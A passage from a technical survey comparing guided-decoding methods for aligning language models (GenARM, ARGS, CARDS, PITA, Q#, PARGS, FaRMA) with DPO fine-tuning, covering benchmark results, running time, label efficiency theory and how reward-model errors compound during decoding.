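Xu and colleagues give margins of error of at most 0.6 points. These are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which alone is about 3 points with only 300 prompts. The leads over the first three methods are still large enough to be real. GenARM and DPO are about level, since they differ by nine prompts.

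GenARM roughly matched DPO fine-tuning without changing the model's weights. The other guides fell well short of DPO. ARGS beat it on 24% of the prompts, Transfer Q\* on 31% and CARDS on 38%.

However, all three competing methods applied the reward model to unfinished text, though it was trained only on complete responses. ARGS and CARDS do this by design. Transfer Q\* is meant to complete the response first, but Xu and colleagues stopped each completion after 20 tokens to save time. They also didn't test a value model trained on the reward model's scores, such as controlled decoding or Q# with a learned reward. So the experiment shows that a guide trained to score tokens beats a reward model applied to unfinished text, but not how GenARM would compare with a full two-stage method.

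### A small guide for a large model

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues steered Tulu 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters with a single 7-billion-parameter guide. An automatic judge compared the models' responses to 805 instructions with those of the unguided 7-billion-parameter model. GenARM did better than ARGS at every size. It beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved more than 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning the large model with DPO.

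ARGS was at a disadvantage in this test. The instructions called for longer responses than the chatbot prompts, and ARGS broke down as the text grew. It produced gibberish with its usual weight of 1.5 on the reward, so Xu and colleagues reduced the weight to 0.4, the largest value that avoided this. *LLMdoctor* (2026), which presents a later method and uses GenARM and ARGS among its baselines, used the same weight for ARGS for the same reason.

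Best-of-16 was a stronger baseline. It generates 16 complete responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so the reward model scores only finished text. GenARM still won the direct comparisons at every size, both in the raw count and after a correction for automatic judges' tendency to favour longer responses.

When the judge compared each method's responses with GPT-4's, best-of-16 overtook GenARM on the length-corrected score and even beat the 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with DPO. Xu and colleagues explain that best-of-16's responses were much shorter than GPT-4's, which raises the corrected score. Without the correction, GenARM still scored higher than best-of-16. Xu and colleagues conclude that GenARM is better overall, which is reasonable given the direct comparisons, but the reversal shows how much the result can depend on which opponent is used and how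 length is treated.

Xu and colleagues also compared GenARM with reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. That reinforcement learning method has two stages and changes the model's parameters. GenARM achieved a similar balance between the two goals without retraining for each weighting.

### Direct guides and learned value models

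Rashid and colleagues ran the missing comparison with a learned value model in 2024. They tested their prefix-trained guide, which they call PARGS, against ARGS and controlled decoding. Rashid and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with different models and added FaRMA, which scores a prefix by the best response that can follow it. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored the results:

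| Task and reference model | No guide | ARGS | Controlled decoding | PARGS | FaRMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 2.36 | – |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −1.08 | −0.88 | – |
| General instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.21 | – |
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.63 | 1.80 |

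The scales differ between rows, so only the order within a row is meaningful. That order is nearly the same in every row, with the direct guides ahead of ARGS and ARGS ahead of controlled decoding. But each average covers only 50 or 100 responses, and many of the gaps are small. In the first dialogue test, PARGS was not significantly better than either rival. In the second summary test, PARGS and ARGS differed by 0.10, with standard errors of 0.16 or more.

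GPT-4's judgements mostly agree. It preferred PARGS to controlled decoding for 75% of the summaries from GPT-2 Large and for just over half of the replies in the other two 2024 tasks. It preferred PARGS to ARGS for 73% of the summaries, but the margin was smaller on general instructions, where PARGS won 42% of the comparisons and lost 35%. Human evaluators also preferred PARGS to both rivals, though there were only 20 evaluations for each.

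The strength of the guidance can matter more than the method. When Rashid and colleagues varied PARGS's weight on the summaries, the average reward rose from about 0 at a weight of 0.5 to 3.88 at 1.5, then fell to 2.65 at 2.5. Both changes are larger than the 0.79 gap between PARGS and ARGS in the main test. A method can look much worse than another just because its weight is less well chosen. None of these comparisons shows each method at several strengths and equal KL divergence.

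Other researchers have also had trouble with controlled decoding, so its poor results may not be due to a lack of effort on a baseline. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proposes a way of adjusting rewards for guided decoding, so a working value model would have supported its proposal. In one set-up, the value model did not usefully predict the rewards of completed responses, although the same architecture had worked in two others. ARGS avoided the problem because it has no value model to train. The second stage, training the value model, can therefore fail even when the reward model is good.

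### Reward models that score finished text

Reward models did much better in these tests when they scored complete responses. In the 2024 experiments, choosing the best of ten responses gave an average reward of 0.17 in dialogue and 1.15 on general instructions, compared with −0.88 and 0.21 for PARGS. GPT-4 also preferred the best-of-ten responses in both tasks. PARGS was slightly ahead only on the summaries, with an average reward of 2.36 against 2.2.

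A small test with people suggests the same thing. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two summaries looked more promising, then checked how often an ordinary reward model's scores matched their choices. The scores matched about half the time or less, no better than chance, when the summaries were 25%, 50% or 75% complete, and 80% of the time when they were complete. There were only about ten pairs at each length, so these figures are very rough.

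Together, these results suggest that the reward models in the chat and summary work were good enough, and that much of their information was lost in the conversion to token scores. But in Bobbili and colleagues' experiments, the problem seems to have been the reward model itself, since the second stage worked well with the true reward.

CARDS, which applies the reward model to segments of text, also did well. In the 2025 tests, Rashid and colleagues set its target reward to DPO's average score. With that target, it scored 1.73 on summaries, below FaRMA, and 1.92 in dialogue, slightly above FaRMA. With a target about twice as high for summaries and two and a half times as high for dialogue, its scores rose to 2.16 and 2.81, both higher than FaRMA's, but generation took about nine or ten times as long as with FaRMA.

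These scores probably overstate the quality of CARDS's responses. The target and the evaluation used the same scale, which suggests that the same reward model both guided and judged the responses. In one published example, a CARDS response to a question about how to be morally good drifted into a passage about an HIV protein. CARDS's replies to the same prompt were also far more alike than FaRMA's. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, ten dialogue replies averaged 0.86 for CARDS and 0.24 for FaRMA.

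### Adding preference losses to a value model

The two routes can also be combined. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) starts from RE-Control, an existing two-stage method in which a small network learns to predict a reward model's final score from the language model's internal activations. During generation, RE-Control adjusts those activations to raise the predicted score, so it needs access to the model's internals, unlike a guide that only reweights tokens.

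Pref-CTRL keeps the reward model and adds two losses based on preference pairs. One is the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the network's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The other is the squared difference between its scores for the model's own response and for the preferred response, which discourages extreme values:

−log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)) + (V(own response) − V(preferred))²

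Ashrafi and colleagues tested Pref-CTRL on two preference datasets and two reference models, with three language models as judges. Pref-CTRL trained with both losses had a higher win rate than RE-Control in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain was 6.7 points, but ten were under 2 points. The smallest was 0.2 points, or two responses out of 1,000. Ashrafi and colleagues mark this gain as statistically significant, but a difference of two responses is too small to be significant.

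Adding preference pairs to the value model's reward training through the Bradley–Terry loss alone raised the win rate in six comparisons and lowered it in the other six. The gains were consistent only with the second loss, which uses the preferred response as a reference point and leaves out the rejected one.

Pref-CTRL also did about 2 points better on two datasets it hadn't trained on. These results suggest that preference pairs contain a little useful information that the value model doesn't get from the reward model's scores. The experiment can't show whether the reward model is needed, because every version tested used it.

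### Running time

Xu and colleagues measured how long each method took to generate 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter reference model and a guide or reward model of the same size. GenARM took 7.3 seconds, ARGS 7.7, CARDS 87.1, and Transfer Q\* 130.5, even with its completions cut to 20 tokens.

Such times depend heavily on the implementation, so they are hard to compare across papers. CARDS took eleven times as long as ARGS in this test, but in the 2025 tests by Rashid and colleagues it took about half as long as ARGS on summaries, and its developers also found it faster. ARGS was probably faster in this test because it scored its ten candidates in parallel.

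In the 2025 tests, generating 100 summaries took 2 minutes without a guide and 5 minutes with FaRMA. PARGS took 31 minutes, ARGS 32 and controlled decoding 29. FaRMA was faster because it scores every possible next token in one pass, while the other three ran the guide separately for each candidate. PARGS, a direct method, was about as slow as the two-stage ones.

The direct route is therefore not inherently faster. Q# and PITA both score 20 candidates in one pass, and a value model could also use FaRMA's output layer. Speed also depends on the size of the guide relative to the reference model. Rashid and colleagues estimated that PARGS added 4.3 times the reference model's computation with GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times with Llama 2 7B, which is about 20 times as large as the guide. Choosing the best of ten responses always adds nine times the reference model's computation.

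Training a guide doesn't always take less compute than fine-tuning, either. For the summaries, FaRMA trained for 70 minutes on four graphics processors, or 4.7 processor-hours. DPO with low-rank adaptation took 2.5 processor-hours on the same kind of hardware, and the resulting model wrote summaries more than twice as fast. In that experiment the guide was as large as the reference model. A guide saves compute when it is much smaller than the model it steers, as in the experiment with 7 and 70 billion parameters. It is also useful when only the developer can change the model's weights.

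## Which route needs fewer preference labels?

Nobody has yet shown that the direct route needs fewer preference labels. In theory, fitting a reward model first should need fewer when good responses are easier to recognise than to write. PITA, the direct method that collects new comparisons as it trains, needs a label for each one.

### Labels, rollouts and computing

Training a guide can use preference labels, unlabelled rollouts and compute. Each label requires a judgement from a person or an automatic judge, whereas a rollout requires only the compute to generate it. Replacing labels with rollouts therefore saves money whenever people do the labelling.

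The two-stage route uses labels only to fit the reward model, which can then score as many new rollouts as the developer generates. PITA has no reward model, so it needs a label for every completion it samples. With 1,000 prefixes, 4 samples from each and 2 rounds of training, it needs 1,000 × 4 × 2 = 8,000 labels.

| Method | Preference labels | Rollouts for training |
|---|---|---|
| Q# with a learned reward | The pairs that train the reward model | As many as the developer can afford |
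| GenARM | The same pairs | None |
| PITA, in this example | 8,000 new comparisons | 8,000 samples and 2,000 greedy completions |

A total of 8,000 labels is small compared with the 112,000 pairs Khanov and colleagues used to train their reward model, but four labels per prefix are too few to estimate each prefix's chance of winning precisely. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from four comparisons has a standard error of 25 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes 100 comparisons. PITA's classifier therefore has to rely mostly on similarities between prefixes. A reward model could score 100 rollouts from the same prefix without new labels, although its mistakes would affect many of those scores.

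New labels cost little when a machine supplies them, as in all of Bobbili and colleagues' experiments. Human labels cost much more. At a minute each, 8,000 comparisons take 133 hours, and the annotators can't start on the second half until the first guide is ready. With PITA, a developer who switches to a new reference model may have to pay for labels again, whereas a reward model can score the new rollouts without them. A reward model could also label PITA's comparisons, but that would make PITA a two-stage method.

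Guides that learn from a fixed dataset need no extra labels. Xu and colleagues, for example, train GenARM on the same preference datasets as an ordinary reward model. The guides trained on those labels can still differ in quality.

Bobbili and colleagues conclude from their mathematics results that PITA is more sample-efficient and needs less labelled data. Their experiments don't test this, because they never vary the number of labels while keeping the rest of training the same. They also halved the reward model's data in the one-round version to keep the totals comparable, and so treated rollouts as if they were as scarce as labels. A developer who pays people for labels but can generate rollouts cheaply would have no reason to halve the labels.

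### PITA's regret bound

Bobbili and colleagues also prove a bound on PITA's regret, the total amount by which the guide falls short of the best possible value over all training rounds. The proof uses the linear reward described earlier, θ · Φ(y), with d known features and unknown weights θ. The features could come from a language model's internal representation of the response. The feature and weight vectors have lengths of at most L and B, respectively.

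The proof also assumes coverage, meaning that the labelled completions vary in the same ways as the text that guided models generate. If a guide could steer towards a kind of text that never appears in the comparisons, the labels wouldn't determine that text's reward, and the bound would be useless.

With probability at least 1 − δ, n labels give an estimate of θ whose error is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

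where C is a constant and λ is a small smoothing term. Multiplying this by a number that measures coverage gives the bound on the shortfall in each round. If λ is small enough to ignore, halving the error takes four times as many labels. Labels accumulate from round to round, so the bound on the shortfall shrinks, and the bound on total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The constant γ depends on how large the rewards can be:

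γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB))

γ equals p(1 − p), where p is the Bradley–Terry probability that one response beats another when their rewards differ by LB. A smaller γ means that each label carries less information about the size of the reward gap. For example, the better response wins 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so telling those two gaps apart takes more than a thousand comparisons.

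Moving LB from 1 to 5 lowers γ from 0.197 to 0.0066. Since γ² multiplies n in the bound, keeping the same guarantee takes about 870 times as many labels. The proof in the appendix uses 2LB instead of LB, because the features of two responses can differ by up to 2L. With 2LB, the factor is about 5.3 million. Both factors are worst cases, and most pairs have gaps smaller than the largest possible, so the number of labels needed in practice should rise far less.

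The bound can't explain PITA's results in mathematics, where correct answers are always preferred to wrong ones. Preferences this consistent would require an infinite reward gap, so no finite B satisfies the bound's assumption.

The bound doesn't show that PITA needs fewer labels than the two-stage route, either, because the proof itself uses the two-stage route. It estimates θ by maximum likelihood, just as one fits a reward model, and then computes soft values by averaging exp(θ · Φ(y)/η) over the reference model's rollouts. The proof doesn't cover PITA's practical shortcut of using average win probabilities. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of the same form for two-stage fine-tuning. When the features have length at most 1, the constant in that bound matches the 2LB version of γ.

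### When a reward is easier to learn than a policy

The closest theory on how many preference labels are needed is about fine-tuning. It compares DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model and then trains the language model, or policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions, where training finds the exact optimum for both and the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy.

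With limited labels, though, the reward may be much easier to learn than the policy. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Learning the reward requires only comparisons in which reaching the exit without passing through a wall beats everything else, while learning the policy directly requires comparisons that show which way to go at every point in the maze. Once a computer has the reward, it can work out the route without any more labels.

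Nika and colleagues quantify this for a reward with d_R features and a policy with d_P features. Both methods pay a cost for staying close to the reference model. Apart from that cost and some constants, their shortfalls in reward are

RLHF: √(d_R/n)

DPO: d_P/(ηn)

Suppose both routes use 100 features and η = 0.1. With 1,000 labels, the formulas give 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. The two values are equal at 10,000 labels. With 100,000 labels, they are 0.03 for RLHF and 0.01 for DPO.

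So DPO seems to do better with enough labels, but only for a fixed η. The reward given up by staying close to the reference model grows with η, so DPO does best overall if η falls as labels accumulate. Its shortfall then becomes √(d_P/n), and the comparison depends only on the number of features. If the policy has ten times as many features as the reward, DPO needs about ten times as many labels. Nika and colleagues argue that such differences are more likely in tasks with many steps.

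DPO can instead have the advantage if the reward model is too simple. When no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward, RLHF has an error that more labels can't remove. DPO can reduce this error by lowering η, as long as its policy can represent the optimal policy.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also find that either method can do better under perfect optimisation, depending on which model cannot represent the right answer. For limited data, they construct a case where RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO because the true reward is sparse, meaning only a few of many possible features matter.

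Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one model with DPO on human comparisons. For the second, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used fewer human comparisons. Scoring new summaries with a reward model therefore improved results without more human labels, although nearly tripling the number of posts hardly raised the win rate.

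Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a full-sized one. The gap shrank to about 1 point when they made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, and it disappeared when they made judging harder by rewarding word overlap with a particular human-written summary. They tested one task and small models, and they say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered.

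### What carries over to guides

In the same experiments, Swamy and colleagues fitted a reward made of summed token log probabilities, the form GenARM uses. It ranked held-out pairs less accurately than an ordinary reward model with the same starting point and training data, and it was worse at picking the best of many summaries. DPO's log ratio did worse still. So GenARM probably learns less from each label about which finished response is better. Its wins over ARGS don't contradict this, because ARGS runs its reward model on unfinished text.

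More generally, Swamy and colleagues point out that an optimal policy's next-token scores are its soft values, apart from a constant at each prefix, so learning soft values from labels is as hard as learning the policy. A guide's ideal scores are also soft values, so the direct route has to learn these complicated values from scarce labels. The two-stage route uses the labels to learn the simpler reward, then learns the soft values from rollouts.

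This argument is weaker for guides than for fine-tuning. Its soft values treat every continuation as equally available, but a guide corrects a reference model that already writes fluent text, so it may have less to learn. Saving labels also helps little if the second stage fails, which sometimes happens even with a good reward model.

Unlike ordinary DPO, PITA collects fresh labels. Shi and colleagues show that a version of DPO that also gathers new comparisons during training can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions but neither can represent the right one. PITA might have a similar advantage, but Shi and colleagues compare the quality of the final policies, not the number of labels each method needs.

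Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that fresh labels may add little. They used a model to write pairs of summaries, had GPT-4o label them, and trained the model on these labels with DPO. They also fitted a reward model to the labels and used it to label the original model's summaries. Training on the reward model's labels worked about as well as training on GPT-4o's. They then used the reward model to label summaries from the DPO-trained model, and another round of training raised the win rate further without new labels from GPT-4o. PITA would have needed new labels for that round.

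### Choosing by comparison

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when a learner can pick good responses given a finite number of labels. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the reference model produces a good one with at least some minimum probability. The learner trains on labelled responses to several prompts. For a new prompt, it gets k responses from the reference model and must choose a good one.

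The answer depends on a quantity that Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. Suppose that exactly one response is good in each pair on a list of response pairs. If every possible choice of the good responses is consistent with some allowed reward function, labels on some pairs reveal nothing about the others. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest such list. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if this number is finite and impossible if it is infinite.

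Their method learns to compare responses instead of scoring them:

1. Take two random responses to each training prompt, and keep the pairs in which one is good and the other bad.
2. Train a comparator to pick the good response in each pair.
3. For a new prompt, compare every response with every other, and choose the one with the most wins.

Suppose 3 of 10 responses are good, and the comparator is right whenever it compares a good response with a bad one. Each good response then beats all 7 bad ones. A bad response can beat at most the 6 other bad ones, so the response with the most wins must be good. It doesn't matter how the comparator chooses between two good responses or two bad ones.

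The number of training prompts that guarantees success grows roughly as k²(d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the alignment dimension and ε is the acceptable failure rate. If the reference model writes a good response 20% of the time and ε is 5%, 19 responses per prompt are enough. The trained comparator makes the 171 comparisons in the tournament between them, so these need no new labels.

Comparing responses can be much easier than judging them one at a time. Suppose a response is good if it is shorter than some limit, and the limit varies unpredictably between prompts. A model that labels single responses as good or bad has to guess the limit for each new prompt, but a comparator can choose the shorter response, which is good if either one is. Hanneke and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that learning a good-or-bad reward first can fail even when a comparator would succeed.

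This result doesn't apply to ordinary reward models, because they can give a response any real-valued score. In the example, a Bradley–Terry reward model could rank every pair correctly by giving shorter responses higher scores. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued rewards are enough in general. They also leave open the case of true preference pairs, since the labels they study mark individual responses as good or bad. Their comparator works only on finished responses, so guiding each token with it would still require a way to score prefixes.

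## How do errors build up along each route?

Both routes train on imperfect labels and then exponentiate the guide's scores, which can turn small errors into large ones. The two-stage route fits a reward model before fitting the guide, while the direct route fits only the guide.

### From label to text on the two-stage route

Suppose annotators accidentally pick the wrong response in one pair out of ten. A response with a reward 2 higher than the other's should win 88% of comparisons, but with these mistakes it wins only 80%. A reward model fitted to the labels would estimate this gap as 1.4 and a gap of 4 as about 2. Random mistakes like these shrink the rewards without changing their order, so they act much like a larger η. A bias that annotators share is worse. If they tend to favour longer replies, collecting more labels only makes the reward model favour length more reliably.

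The reward model adds errors because it has to generalize from a limited number of pairs. It scores some responses too high and others too low, and the value model learns these scores as if they were correct. The value model also mispredicts how the reference model will finish a text, especially after prefixes unlike those it trained on.

Decoding then magnifies any remaining error. Overestimating a response's reward by 0.2 multiplies its odds by exp(0.2/η), which is 1.5 at η = 0.5 and 7.4 at η = 0.1. At η = 0.1, a response that should appear 1% of the time appears 7% of the time.

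A few overestimates can also distort the score of a whole branch. Suppose every completion of tokens A and B should get a reward of 0.5, but the reward model gives 5% of B's completions a reward of 1. With η = 0.1, the average of exp(r/η) is 8.4 times as high for B as for A, so the guide multiplies the odds of choosing B over A by 8.4. After B, 89% of the guided completions are overrated ones. If the reward model had given those completions a reward of 0 instead, B's weight would have fallen by only 5%. Mean-value guidance, as in controlled decoding, would multiply the odds of B by only 1.3 in the original example. So the soft value is the right score when the reward is right, but it is more sensitive than the mean to a few overestimates.

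### Why guidance finds the overestimates

A reward model can be right on average over the reference model's text and still overestimate the reward of the text that a guide produces. This is because the guide raises the probability of any response with a high score, even if the score is high only because the reward model is wrong. Suppose the reward model's errors on the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, and are independent of the true reward. With η = 0.1, it overestimates the reward of the guided model's responses by an average of 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4.

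In this example the true reward is no lower than it would be with a perfect reward model, but the guided model moves further from the reference model, by a KL divergence of 2, without increasing the true reward.

The damage is greater when the errors are larger on unfamiliar text. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are unlike anything in the preference data, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on those responses and 0.1 on the rest. Even if both kinds of response are equally good and the errors average zero on each, 36% of the guided responses will be unfamiliar at η = 0.1. If the unfamiliar responses are slightly worse, quality falls while the reward model's scores rise.

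Researchers call this over-optimisation. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in fine-tuning, where a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons has to score text from a policy that keeps changing. The CARDS results with Mistral 7B look like over-optimisation in guided decoding, since almost all of the gain disappeared on a different reward model.

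### What remains without a reward model

The direct route avoids errors from a separate reward model, but it learns from the same kind of labels, with the same random errors and biases. It also has to work out which tokens made a reply preferred. Suppose the preferred replies in many pairs begin with "Certainly" and also get the facts right. A guide like GenARM's can fit these labels by giving a high score to "Certainly" or to the correct facts, because training uses only the total score for each reply. A guide that gave the high score to "Certainly" would favour it during decoding, whatever came next. A reward model could learn the same shortcut, but it doesn't have to divide its score among tokens.

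Approximate decoding adds further errors, such as those from GenARM's rescaling at every token. Errors in the reward are also still exponentiated. In the chatbot experiment, GenARM's settings corresponded to η = 0.05, so an error of 0.2 in the reward implied by its token scores would multiply a response's odds by 55.

PITA can be even more sensitive to prediction errors, because it raises the predicted odds of winning to the power 1/η. With η = 0.1, predicting 52% when the right figure is 50% multiplies a token's weight by 2.2, and predicting 97% instead of 95% multiplies it by about 200. Under Q#'s formula for right-or-wrong rewards, the same two mistakes would change the weight by only 4% and 2%. The effect is smaller because Q# applies the exponential to the known rewards of 0 and 1, and uses the predicted probability only to average the results.

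### How errors grow with length

Suppose every next-token weight is at most 1% too high or too low. In the worst case for a particular response, each of its tokens gets a weight 1% too high and all the alternatives get weights 1% too low. Each token's probability can then be too high by a factor of up to 1.01/0.99. Over 100 tokens, these errors multiply to (1.01/0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4, and over 1,000 tokens to nearly 500 million. Keeping every weight within 1% is also hard, because at η = 0.1 every soft value must be accurate to about 0.001.

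Real errors usually cancel partly. If they are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the typical error over 100 tokens is about 10%. Errors build up when they have the same sign, for example when a guide slightly overrates polite words throughout a reply.

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a reward for texts without a c. The exact guide blocks c and chooses a and b with equal probability. If the estimated value is 10% too high after every a, the guide chooses a 52.4% of the time. A text of 100 letters then has about 52 a's instead of 50, which is hard to notice because chance typically moves the count by 5. A text of 10,000 letters has about 5,238 instead of 5,000, when chance typically moves the count by only 50. Almost none of these longer texts would be typical of the ideal distribution, although all of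 them would still earn the full reward.

Their second example is a value estimate that arrives one token late. The model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. With the correct scores and their choice of η, the guided model would write a 1 about 73% of the time. The late estimate gives both candidate tokens the same score, so the guide has no effect, even though its value for every prefix is within a factor of two of the correct one.

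They also prove that if every soft value is within ε of the correct one, a guided response of H tokens falls short of the best possible value of the standard objective by at most 2Hε on average. For 100 tokens and an ε of 0.001, this limit is 0.2.

The length doesn't matter if the estimates are consistent, meaning that the weight of a prefix, exp(soft value/η), equals the average weight after one more token under the reference model's probabilities. Consistent estimates are exact for some other reward, and sampling token by token gives that reward's ideal distribution. The log ratio between a tuned model and its own reference model is always consistent in this sense, but a value model trained by regression may not be. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why, in earlier experiments, such implicit values guided the choice of single tokens better than explicit values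 did.

This is an advantage for one kind of direct guide, but it assumes that the value of every prefix is within a fixed factor of the correct one. A log-ratio guide computes that value by multiplying token ratios. If each ratio is 1% too high, the value is 2.7 times too high after 100 tokens, so the guide is still harder to learn for longer sequences. GenARM's scores don't have the property in general, and neither do log ratios applied to a different base model.

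### Do implicit rewards generalize as well?

Removing the reward model helps only if the reward implied by the guide's token scores is accurate enough to replace it. Several researchers have compared the explicit reward from an ordinary reward model with one output to the implicit reward given by DPO's log ratio. They trained both on the same pairs and counted how often each ranked new pairs correctly.

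Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the original dataset the two kinds were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

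The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated the cause with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three training runs for each, and separate experiments on chat and mathematics. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

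| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

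The explicit models did much better than the implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They had no such advantage on new subjects, and the implicit models trained on chat were 10 points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain that last result.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness with new wording to how implicit models learn. Training raises the probability of the exact tokens in the preferred response. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising "yes" can lower "sure", although the two mean the same thing. An explicit model instead computes its score from the language model's internal features, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. In a simple test, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement to replies that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the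 original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

They also tested the idea that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, even though they couldn't write a single correct route. This is evidence against the idea that implicit rewards rank pairs less accurately because writing is harder than recognising. That difficulty might still explain why DPO's policies do worse than those trained with a reward model, as Swamy and colleagues argued.

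These results are the best reason to doubt that removing the reward model removes its errors. They probably apply to GenARM, because the gap remained when Razin and colleagues left out the reference model, and the reward then has the same form as GenARM's. They apply less clearly to PITA, whose classifier predicts a single number for each prefix, much as an explicit reward model does for a response. The accuracies are all for finished responses, not token scores.

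### Finding the source of an error

A developer can test a separate reward model on held-out pairs before building a guide from it. The test should include paraphrased responses and, once a guided model exists, responses from that model, since the reward model will have to score them. Accuracy isn't enough, because it measures only which response scores higher, while the guide also depends on the size of the gap. If the reward model predicts an 88% chance of winning for a group of pairs, the favoured response should win about 88% of them.

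Another simple check is to plot the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Bobbili and colleagues did this, and they attribute the low accuracy of Q# in their one-round experiment to poor separation between the two sets of scores.

The other failures need different checks:

| Possible failure | How to check |
|---|---|
| Noisy or biased labels | Ask other annotators to label a sample again, and see whether winners tend to share an irrelevant feature such as length |
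| Value-model error | Sample 100 completions of a prefix, score them with the same reward model, and compare the average of exp(r/η) with the guide's prediction |
| Over-optimisation | Strengthen the guidance in steps, and look for the point where the guiding reward still rises but a separate judge's ratings fall |
| Growth with length | Compare the weight of a prefix with the average weight after one more token, and repeat the quality tests on longer responses |

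Direct guides can also be tested. GenARM's token scores add up to a reward that can rank held-out pairs, and PITA's predicted win rates can be checked against new comparisons. But these tests come after the guide has been trained, and a poor result could come from either the labels or the way credit was assigned to tokens. On the two-stage route, researchers can also replace the learned reward with the true one, where it is known, and measure how much the guide improves.

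### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a larger η. In the bell-curve example, raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the average overestimate from 0.4 to 0.08. It also weakens the useful part of the guidance by the same factor, so it reduces the effect of errors without making the scores more accurate. Zhou and colleagues' guide can at least be tried at several strengths without retraining.

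Another remedy is to train on text that the guide has steered, as Q# and PITA do from their second round. After its second round, PITA stayed much closer to the reference model, as one would expect if the first guide had overrated unfamiliar text. When Q# uses a learned reward, though, new rollouts correct only the value model. The same reward model scores them, so its overestimates remain unless people also compare some of the new responses. PITA does collect new labels, but the reference model writes the completions without guidance, so nobody compares responses that the guide has steered all the way to the end.

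A value model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained one on reasoning problems, using 16 completions of each prefix. If half of all completions succeed, the share in a sample of 16 has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Their model therefore doesn't treat the observed share as exact. It predicts a chance of success, μ, and a concentration, κ, which together give a standard deviation of

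√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

If μ is 0.8, the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.05 as κ rises from 3 to 63. When choosing the best of 16 solutions, giving less credit to those with many uncertain steps raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, compared with an ordinary value model. The experiments tested the choice between finished solutions, not token-by-token guidance. The method also can't detect a mistaken reward, because a reward model that is wrong in the same way about all 16 completions would make the value model more confident.

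Guiding fewer tokens leaves fewer chances for errors to build up. Guiding only 20 of 100 tokens lowers the worst-case factor in the earlier example from 7.4 to 1.5. However, Hu and colleagues' method guides the tokens where the reference model is most uncertain. The guide has the most influence there, so a wrong score can do the most harm.

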